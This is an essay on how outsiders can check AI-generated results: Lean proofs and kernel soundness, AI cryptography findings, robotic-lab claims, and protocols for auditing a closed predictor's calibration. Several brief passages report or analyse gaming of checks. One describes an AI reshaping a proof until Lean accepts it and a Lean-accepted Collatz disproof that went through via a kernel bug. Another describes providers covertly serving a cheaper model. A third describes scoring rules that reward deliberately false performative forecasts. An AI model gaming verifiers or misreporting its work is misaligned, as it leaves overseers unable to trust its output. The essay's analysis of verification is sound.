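An expert would spot that mistake quickly, but other statements are much longer. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, now has an AI-generated formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Among the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, he found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

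The written proof can be wrong even when the formal statement is faithful. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, note that an AI translating a written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is faithful, the theorem is still true, but readers who use the written proof to learn why may be studying a faulty argument.

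The next step is to inspect the proof's assumptions. Lean lets an author mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it in later. An author could also declare the desired theorem an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs use three standard ones, including the axiom of choice, so anything else on the list needs an explanation.

Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks every step of the proof. If the kernel is sound, this check doesn't depend on the reliability of the AI that wrote the proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whether a simple procedure always leads back to the number 1. Lean's kernel accepted it because a missing check had made the kernel unsound. A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted it because the copy in use was a week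 old and still had an unrelated bug (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report that isolated the fault.

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, used the episode to question the value of second checkers, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura, Lean's creator, reported that a specialised OpenAI model had since found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These results show that two checkers written by different people often have different faults, but not how often a second checker catches a mistake in an honest author's proof, because people were looking for these faults deliberately.

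By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have faults. His colleagues therefore translated con-leche into a second programming language, so that the two versions would be unlikely to share a fault. The proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as does most of mathematics.

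### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading 100 pages a day would have needed almost seven years to read that much.

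The statement was the easy part, because other people had already written it. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof appeared, and it was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function has real part one half, except for the known zeros at the negative even numbers. Volunteers put it in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

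Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted a log of his checks on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on a large machine, and con-leche accepted it in just over three (Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He used a newer version of con-leche because the copy that shipped with Lean could not process one definition in the proof. Dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported file. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

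Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, and Claude also wrote con-leche, supervised by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and repeat the checks, which addresses the objection that the company's AI helped to check its own work. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

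On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version proves the same theorems and that all six kernels in the final test accepted it.

Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true well before they could explain why. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with the help of several AI models. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and had reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, but had not fully proved any of them. Alpöge described his work as only a step and said he intended to understand the argument and write it up properly. On the day he released it, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro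 Masullo. The draft was far shorter than Alpöge's proof, but it was written by hand in ordinary prose, so a kernel could not check it. Readers using AI reported problems in it within hours (Torres).

### Lattice cryptography and HAWK

Ten days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to resist quantum computers, rely on it. An internal Claude model found the results, and the proofs were machine-checked in Lean. For these papers, the difficult question was what a correct theorem meant for people who use the standards.

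The main result is a faster quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, whose regular pattern makes encryption more efficient. If n is the size of each structured block, the running time is roughly n raised to the power c × log n, which grows far more slowly than an exponential. The standards use n = 256, and the base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8, so the attack would take about 2 to the power 64c steps. The growth rate alone doesn't determine c, so it doesn't show whether the attack is practical. The attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps if c were 1, which is too few for a comfortable security margin, but 2¹⁰²⁴ if c were 16, which is more than any conceivable machine could perform.

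The value of c rises with the lattice's rank (the number of blocks), so the threat may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part of the algorithm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this point in comments quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). The standards also reach higher security levels by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, whereas the speed-up applies as n grows.

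Anthropic showed the results to several cryptographers two weeks before publication. They belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and calculated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of both standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far beyond practical reach.

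The panel nevertheless expects the attack to improve soon. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. The panel also found reassurance in the other papers, which strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) is calmer, advising those who already use the standards to do nothing for now because a hasty change could introduce mistakes. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

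So the proof settled the theorem, but people still needed cryptographers to estimate c and to judge how likely an improvement was. (Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the details of other cryptographic weaknesses, which Anthropic (2026) describes as unrelated to these papers.)

The HAWK attack, which Anthropic described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), needed much less interpretation. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, the model Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, so halving 128 bits, for example, cuts an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

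HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack was published. They knew the scheme better than anyone and had a strong reason to look for a mistake in the attack, so their decision is more convincing than an outsider's praise. They probably decided faster because nobody had deployed HAWK yet. If banks had been using it, the argument over what to do would have lasted longer, even with the same mathematics.

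### Laboratory claims

No program can verify an experiment the way a proof assistant's kernel verifies a proof, but outsiders can sometimes refute a laboratory claim from the published data. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, mixes and heats powders to make materials predicted by computer. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds, out of 58 attempted, in 17 days, with software choosing the recipes and identifying the products.

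The identification relied on X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so an analyst can calculate the pattern a proposed structure would produce and compare it with the measured one. The team published these comparisons with the paper. The chemists Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton reviewed them and soon had doubts. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues examined each claimed product and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

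Some of the matches were too poor to identify anything. The most common problem was disorder. The predicted compounds had each element in its own fixed positions, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random. Ordering would normally add peaks to the X-ray pattern, and the critics found no good evidence of ordering. They judged that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

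The critics needed the X-ray patterns, but not the software or the robots. If the team had published only a list of 41 compounds, sceptics would have had to make each one themselves to check them. Refuting a claim from its data is also easier than confirming it. A perfect match in a published pattern would still not have shown that the sample was correctly labelled.

AI research reports contain many claims, so auditors usually check a sample. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading papers before it writes a report. A typical run involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, far more than a reader could go through, but the report links each statement to the code or paper behind it. In *Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues say that independent scientists assessed 102 statements from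 three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% accurate.

Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. The low accuracy of interpretations is a concern because they are what most readers want from a report. Errors also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with an independent 79.4% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 32% of the time. The sample was small and newer systems may do better, but the audit shows that a reader who checks only whether the code runs could miss many errors.

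### What the output leaves out

A company can mislead people with genuine results. Suppose a closed model proposes 1,000 compounds, none of which works, and the laboratory test gives a false positive 5% of the time. About 50 compounds will appear to work. If the company publishes only those 50 results, readers cannot tell from the paper that another 950 compounds failed. A second laboratory could discover the problem by repeating the tests, since only two or three of the 50 would probably pass again.

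When a model proves a theorem, its hidden failures matter only if somebody uses the theorem to judge the model's ability. OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 attempted problems was very useful for that purpose, although outsiders had to take it on trust. Hidden failures matter more in cryptography, because a failed search for attacks is evidence of security only if the search was serious. Anthropic said that it had found no better attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, but readers cannot tell from the papers how serious its search was. The review panel therefore urged AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each (CIRG).

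Readers can also rarely tell from an output whether the model had already seen the answer. The false Collatz disproof exploited a nanoda bug that somebody had reported shortly before. Kumar thought this was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had read the report. Kosmos's developers say that three of its discoveries matched findings in manuscripts that it did not access during its runs. The underlying language models may still have seen those manuscripts in training, though any that nobody had posted anywhere could hardly have been in the data. This is hardly a concern for RSA-260, because as far as anyone knows its factors were not available to copy.

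One outcome is weak evidence about whether a single probability was right, as with the 70% chance for compound A. Comparing two predictors on that outcome hardly helps. Suppose one predictor gives a drug a 70% chance of passing its trial, another gives it 30%, and the drug passes. The result favours the first predictor by only 7 to 3, and a forecaster who knew nothing could easily have given the higher probability.

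## How can outsiders test whether a closed predictor's probabilities are right?

Outsiders can test a closed predictor's calibration without access to its weights if they have enough predictions and a guarantee that nobody has dropped the bad ones.

Take 200 independent predictions, each with a stated probability of 90%. If the predictor is well calibrated, about 180 should come true. Chance moves that number around, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. If only 164 come true, the shortfall of 16 is about 3.8 standard deviations. A well-calibrated predictor would do that badly in roughly one audit in 2,600, so the outsiders can conclude that this one is overconfident, without knowing anything about how it works. (The sum assumes independence. If many of the predictions share a cause, 200 of them carry less information than they seem to.)

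If the developer had quietly left out 20 of the 36 failures, 164 of the remaining 180 predictions (91%) would have come true, and the predictor would have looked excellent. Most rules of a good audit exist to prevent such omissions.

### An audit protocol

A full audit has five steps:

1. The developer fixes one version of the predictor, including its search tools and hidden instructions.
2. Outsiders choose the questions, define what counts as a "yes" and announce how they will score the answers.
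3. The predictor answers, and the developer publishes a timestamped commitment to the answers before anyone can know the outcomes.
4. A body independent of the developer decides the outcomes without seeing the predictions.
5. The auditors score every prediction, including refusals, and publish the full list.

The answers are then preregistered predictions, which the developer fixed and timestamped before anyone knew the results. Tests on past events are much weaker. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways in which information from after the supposed forecast date can leak into such a test. For example, the model may have read the outcome in training or found it through a search engine. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) deals with the first problem by using only models whose training data ends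 before the questions begin. It also scans the models' written reasoning for facts they could not have known, but warns that finding none does not rule out memorised outcomes. With a closed model, outsiders would also have to trust the developer about when the training data ends.

The fairest way to choose questions is probably to draw them at random from a list that neither side controls, such as all clinical trials registered in a given month. A developer who picks the questions can pick easy ones. Hostile auditors could pick only cases they expect the predictor to get wrong, which would make even a well-calibrated predictor look bad.

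A fixed model version is harder to enforce. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers who advertise one model and serve another, such as a smaller or compressed version. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), this is hard to detect when the provider substitutes the cheaper model on only a small share of requests. Its test compares the returned text with the probabilities that the advertised model would assign to it, so the auditor needs that model's weights, which outsiders to a closed model don't have. A developer under audit may also be tempted to do the opposite and answer with a stronger system or help from human experts. Outsiders therefore need someone to supervise the run, or hardware that can confirm which model ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the model inside a secure chip, which would sign a statement tying the result to the exact model and set of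 questions used.

The auditors should also name the judges in advance. The preregistered plan for *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) called for a lawyer to review how severe certain errors were, but two AI systems did the review instead, after seeing the original classifications. The paper discloses the change, so readers can allow for it. A late change of judge would be much more damaging in a dispute between a company and its critics.

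A predictor that declines the hard questions can look better than it is, so a test needs a rule for handling refusals. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) sought 3,800 forecasts from each of four models. Each model failed to give between 0.8% and 4.3% of them, and the analysis excluded the missing forecasts. Excluding them probably did little harm in a comparison of prompts, but 4% of 200 predictions is eight, or half the shortfall in the example above. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a testing environment for forecasting agents, instead replaces each unusable answer with equal probabilities for all the options, so a refusal on a yes-or-no question counts as 50%.

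That rule is harsh for rare events, where anyone who knew the base rate would say 1%. Auditors could substitute the base rate, but then a developer would lose little by refusing every difficult question. Either rule works if the auditors announce it beforehand and publish the refusal rate next to the score.

### Sealing a prediction

A developer may have good reasons to keep a prediction secret until the outcome is known, since publishing it could reveal a drug target to competitors or influence the people it is about. A cryptographic commitment lets the developer fix the prediction's text now and show it later. The developer runs the text through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code. Changing even one character of the text changes the code. When the developer later releases the text, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published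 code.

A commitment has to be binding, so that the developer cannot later reveal a different text, and hiding, so that readers cannot work out the text from the commitment. Hashing alone does not hide a short prediction. If the developer publishes the hash of "Compound A works in mice: 70%", a competitor can hash the same sentence with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which of the 101 hashes matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random text, called a salt, before hashing. *Commitments and Zero-Knowledge* (Silde, 2025) explains that hashing does not hide a guessable message unless the message is hashed together with unpredictable random text. With a salt of 32 random bytes, the competitor would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ salts for each percentage, which is infeasible.

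A published hash commits a predictor to one prediction only if the predictor cannot produce two documents with the same hash. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a PlayStation 3 to predict the next president. They published the prediction's hash but kept the name secret, saying they did not want to influence voters. They had actually prepared twelve documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner, and could have waited for the result and released the one naming Barack Obama. They wanted to persuade people to stop using MD5, a hash function for which researchers already knew how to find such collisions. Nobody has published a collision for SHA-256, a common modern hash function.

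Even with a sound hash function, a developer can cheat by publishing twelve separate commitments and opening only the one that turns out right. Auditors can prevent this by requiring a single commitment to the whole list of answers. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a working system of this kind for AI forecasts of events on a prediction market. Each agent hashes all its probabilities for a round together with a 32-byte salt and sends the hash to a public blockchain before a deadline. The agent then reveals the probabilities and the salt, and a program on the blockchain checks that they match the hash and later takes the outcomes from a separately maintained source. An agent therefore cannot reveal only its good answers within a round. But anyone can register an agent, so a developer could enter ten and advertise the best. An audit of one named predictor avoids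 this by allowing only one entry and giving the worst possible score to any commitment the developer fails to open.

The timestamp should come from somebody other than the developer. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* used OpenTimestamps, a service that proves a file existed by a certain time by recording its hash in the Bitcoin blockchain. For four steps of the study, the record of the plan came before the first results. For three others it came 5 to 22 minutes after them, so readers have only the study's own logs as evidence that the plan came first.

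Anthropic already publishes commitments for software vulnerabilities that its models have found. Its public ledger listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026, and the company reveals the details of each finding only after the software's maintainers have had time to fix it. Withdrawn entries stay on the list with a label, which is good practice. However, the dates come from Anthropic's own records, and the company says that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. This hardly matters for fixing bugs, but it would be a serious weakness in a forecasting audit, which has to establish that the forecast came before the outcome.

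### Scoring the answers

Auditors need a proper scoring rule, which is a score that forecasters expect to do best on by reporting the probabilities they believe. The two best-known examples are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to papers from 1950 and 1952.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the forecaster believes that the probability is q, its expected score is

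q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's report does not affect the last term. The squared term is smallest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting the derivative to zero again gives p = q. The absolute difference between p and x is not proper, although it looks just as reasonable. The table shows the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance.

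| Reported probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If forecasts are scored by the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, a forecaster does best by claiming certainty. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains another defect, in the rule that counts how often the predictor is on the right side of 50%. A forecaster loses nothing by being honest under that rule but has no reason to be precise, because 51% and 99% get the same score.

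The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. If a disaster happens after one predictor gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 1.000, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic score is better for questions about small risks, although *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes a long-standing complaint that it has no upper limit and reacts strongly to small changes. If an event that the predictor called impossible happened, its average score would be infinite from then on. Auditors can avoid that by limiting answers to between, say, 0.01% and 99.99%, as long as they tell the developer first.

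An average score mixes several qualities. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. The auditor groups predictions that have the same stated probability, and then

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened, so it depends only on the questions. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and b, so it measures how well the predictor separates likely events from unlikely ones.

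For example, the predictor might add 200 predictions at 20% to the 200 at 90%, with 36 of the new ones coming true. Half of the 400 events happened, so the uncertainty is 0.25. The gaps between stated and observed frequencies are 8 and 2 percentage points, which gives a calibration error of (0.08² + 0.02²)/2 = 0.0034. The observed frequencies, 82% and 18%, are each 32 points from the overall 50%, so the resolution is 0.1024. The formula gives a Brier score of 0.25 + 0.0034 − 0.1024 = 0.151.

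Nearly all of this predictor's advantage over a constant answer of 50%, which would score 0.25, comes from resolution. The constant answer would have a calibration error of zero on these questions, even though it is useless. The audit clearly detected overconfidence, but this adds very little to the predictor's total score, so auditors should publish the score's components as well as the total.

### How many predictions are enough?

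The same 82% success rate would have been much weaker evidence of miscalibration in a smaller audit. If 41 of 50 predictions made at 90% come true, the shortfall is 1.9 standard deviations, which is not enough for the usual test at the 5% level to reject calibration. The developer could then truthfully report no significant miscalibration, even though the audit was too small to detect any but large errors.

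Auditors should therefore calculate the sample size first. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a standard formula for telling a stated frequency p₀ from a true frequency p₁:

N = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a calibrated predictor, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance (the test's power) of catching a predictor whose true frequency is p₁.

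| Stated probability | True frequency | Predictions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 85% | 316 |
| 90% | 89% | about 7,250 |
| 1% | 2% | about 980 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 9,900 |

NIST also describes a correction that adds 20 predictions to the second row and 100 to the fourth. These sample sizes are for a single stated probability, so an auditor who wants to check the 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% answers separately needs a sample for each.

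The rows for rare events matter a great deal for safety. If a predictor puts a risk at 1% when it is really 2%, 980 predictions would produce about 20 events instead of the expected 10, and those ten extra events would be the only evidence of the error. When the events are accidents or failed trials, a field may take decades to accumulate enough of them.

Comparing a closed predictor with a public baseline also requires waiting for many predictions to resolve. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent needs about 350 resolved predictions to show that its average Brier score beats the market's by 0.02, and about 1,400 to show an advantage of 0.01. These figures assume that the agent typically disagrees with the market by 15 percentage points. In their simulations, three agents had better information than the market price. After 350 predictions, all three were ahead by 0.003 to 0.005,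 but no lead was statistically significant.

If an auditor checks only the average, a larger sample will not reveal errors that cancel out. A predictor might say 90% for every protein but be right 95% of the time about familiar proteins and 85% of the time about unfamiliar ones. With equal numbers of each, it would pass the overall test, yet the overall figure could mislead a chemist working on unfamiliar proteins. *Bet on Features* (2026) shows that such coarse audits rarely reject a calibrated forecaster but can miss errors that appear only in certain kinds of case. Its method, which lets the auditor's test depend on features of each case, caught errors of this type in forecasts of store sales.

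### Tests that stay valid whenever the audit stops

Ordinary tests reject calibrated predictors too often if an auditor repeats them as outcomes arrive. An auditor who tests at the 5% level after each tenth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly reject a calibrated predictor about 19% of the time. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months, an ordinary test at that point is no longer valid, but if she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and not show in the full year's data.

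Their solution is to test the predictor by betting against it. The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets at the odds implied by the predictor's probabilities. For example, an auditor who suspects that claims given a 90% probability come true only 80% of the time can multiply the capital by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, whenever such a claim comes true, and by 0.2/0.1 = 2 whenever one fails. If 90% is right, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the auditor should expect no profit. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The auditor can therefore check the capital after every outcome, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and reject calibration at the 5% level.

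In the audit of 200 predictions, with 164 successes and 36 failures, the capital would end at about 280. An auditor who bet on overconfidence would lose money if the predictor were too cautious. The auditor can guard against this by betting half the capital on overconfidence and half on excessive caution, which would still leave at least 140 here. Arnold and colleagues found in simulations that tests of this kind could compete with conventional ones at detecting miscalibration.

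The same mathematics can produce a range instead of a yes-or-no answer. This range, called a confidence sequence, is an interval for the true value that is updated as data arrive. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that it stays valid under continuous monitoring. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) uses confidence sequences to compare two forecasters' scores. An auditor could use them to report each month how far a closed predictor was ahead of an open one that answered the same questions.

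Such tests also remove a loophole in ordinary audits, where a developer who can choose when the audit ends may stop it while the numbers look good. If the auditors publish the capital after every outcome, everyone can see how much evidence had built up before the end.

### Slow outcomes

Betting tests need care when outcomes take a long time to arrive. If a predictor forecasts next year's inflation every month, twelve forecasts are awaiting outcomes at once, and one oil shock can make all of them wrong. Multiplying the bets' payoffs together would count that shock as twelve separate failures. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes two fixes, one that changes the rule for stopping the test and one that shrinks the bets by a correction factor.

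If a predictor says that a drug will prevent dementia in twenty years, no statistical method can spare auditors the wait to find out whether it was right. They can ask it about earlier signs, such as a change in a blood test within two years, but a predictor might be well calibrated about blood tests and badly calibrated about dementia. In principle, a developer could also use the same method to train a second predictor on old text only, then test it on events that happened after that text was written. *Agentic Forecasting* mentions an extreme example, a model called Talkie whose training data ends in 1930, but considers it too small to forecast reliably. Even if a second predictor did well, its results would be evidence about the training method, and only indirectly about the predictor that people want to use.

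Outsiders can catch some errors without knowing any outcomes, by checking whether the predictor's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose that, across 1,000 drugs, a predictor gives an average chance of 60% that a drug will work and, when asked separately, an average chance of 50% that it will not. The true frequencies must add up to 100%, but these averages add up to 110%, so the average errors on the two kinds of question must total at least 10 percentage points.

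Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out how much such checks can prove. In a preregistered study of four predictors on two datasets, Kato obtained results for seven of the eight combinations and found miscalibration in all seven. The eighth did not qualify for the main study after a pilot. The proven minimum miscalibration, averaged over the questions in each set, ranged from about 3 to 19 percentage points. The tasks were classification problems with quick answers, but the method would work just as well on questions that take decades to resolve.

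The consistency check can only show that a predictor's probabilities are wrong because, as Kato stresses, answers that fit together perfectly may have nothing to do with reality. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that forecasters with inconsistent answers also tend to make larger errors once outcomes are known, but it too treats consistency as at most a necessary condition for accuracy. A developer could also train a predictor to be consistent without making it any more accurate, and the check would then lose most of its value.

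### Conditional predictions

Many useful predictions have the form "if you do this, that will happen". A predictor might estimate that compound A would shrink tumours in 60% of patients who take it and compound B in 40%. If doctors then give everyone compound A, nobody learns whether the 40% was right. The predictor's score would therefore be the same even if it had greatly underestimated every alternative to the compound it ranked highest.

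Auditors can avoid this problem by choosing some of the actions at random. If they test compound B in a random 10% of cases and count each of those results ten times, the expected score is the same as if they had tested it every time, so an honest answer about B again gives the predictor its best expected score. However, the score is noisier, and some patients receive a compound that looks worse. Random choice is acceptable in a laboratory or in a trial where doctors are truly unsure, but not for a question like "what happens if we ignore this outbreak?", so some conditional predictions will stay untested.

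### Predictions that change what they predict

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring makes this assumption, and that one paper stated it as early as 1956. The assumption often fails in practice. For example, a published forecast that a bank will collapse can start a run on it.

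Suppose, for example, that a company's chance of completing a drug trial is 20% plus half of whatever probability the predictor publishes, because a high forecast attracts investors and patients. The only accurate forecast is 40%, which makes the chance exactly 40% and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the predictor publishes 0% instead, the chance falls to 20% and the expected score improves to 0.20. The false forecast scores better because it deters investors, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

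*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a report like the 40% a fixed point, meaning that it is still accurate after people react to it. The paper proves that the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. It shows how to design scores for yes-or-no questions whose best report is as close to a fixed point as desired, provided the prediction's influence is limited. It also proves that no score can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that ordinary proper scores can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of scores that avoids the problem in its model.

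An audit can avoid this more easily by keeping the predictions sealed until the outcomes are known, because nobody can react to a prediction published only as a hash. But once investors start reading the predictor's answers, they can no longer judge from its sealed record how accurate the published forecasts will be. And if the developer trains the predictor on the outcomes of forecasts that people did read, the training may reward answers like the 0%.

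### Questions too hazardous to publish

Some of the questions outsiders most want to ask, such as whether a certain mutation would make a virus spread more easily, are dangerous to answer in public. A commitment can delay publication of an answer, but it does not help if the answer should never be published. Auditors could instead ask harmless questions from the same field. The results would give some evidence, but the predictor may perform differently on dangerous questions, particularly if the developer has removed that material from its training data.

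*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a partial solution for questions whose answers experts already know. The examiners publish the questions with hashes of the correct answers, and a tester hashes the model's answer to see whether it matches. Because the tester must be able to compute the hash, a secret salt cannot protect the answer, and anyone with a short list of candidates can hash each one to find it. *Hashmarks* describes this as an imperfect balance between testing knowledge and preventing people from acquiring it. The method works only for exact answers, so it can show whether a model knows a fact but not whether its probabilities are right.

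For hazardous predictions about unknown outcomes, someone has to see both the answers and the results. A small group of cleared examiners could run the whole protocol in private and publish only the number of questions, the refusal rate and the scores. The public could check the arithmetic and the dates of the commitments, but would have to trust the examiners on everything else.

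## What do existing blind prediction tests show?

Four existing programmes grade predictions made before the answers are public, covering protein structures, earthquakes, weather and world events. A developer can enter most of them without revealing how its system works, and scientists have believed the predictions of closed systems that did well. But the tests need a regular supply of answers that nobody has seen, which many sciences do not have.

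### Protein structures

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to publish a structure tell the organisers, who release only the molecule's sequence. Entrants submit models of the molecule's shape before the real structure comes out. Independent teams compare the models with the real structure, and CASP (2026) bars them from competing in the parts they judge. They reuse the criteria of earlier rounds where possible to keep results comparable, but may add new ones. The best-known score for single proteins runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the protein's backbone lies close to its true position.

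Anyone may enter without handing over code or weights. Entrants must write an abstract describing their method. If they don't, the assessors won't recognize their work and they can't give a talk at the conference.

AlphaFold 2 was a closed model when it entered CASP in 2020, and its code came out more than seven months after the results. Its median score was about 92, close to the accuracy of experiments, and the organisers at first worried that DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, told *Science* that he tested this with a membrane protein whose structure his laboratory had spent ten years failing to work out from X-ray data. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a guide, his team did it in half an hour. DeepMind could not have obtained the answer from anyone, because nobody had it. No outsider had yet run the program when John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said that the problem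 was in some sense solved.

AlphaFold 3, the next closed model, appeared during the 2024 CASP round, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that many groups used it effectively. They must have used the restricted web server, because the code came out only after the prediction season. Outsiders were therefore testing AlphaFold 3 on unpublished structures while its critics were still waiting for the code.

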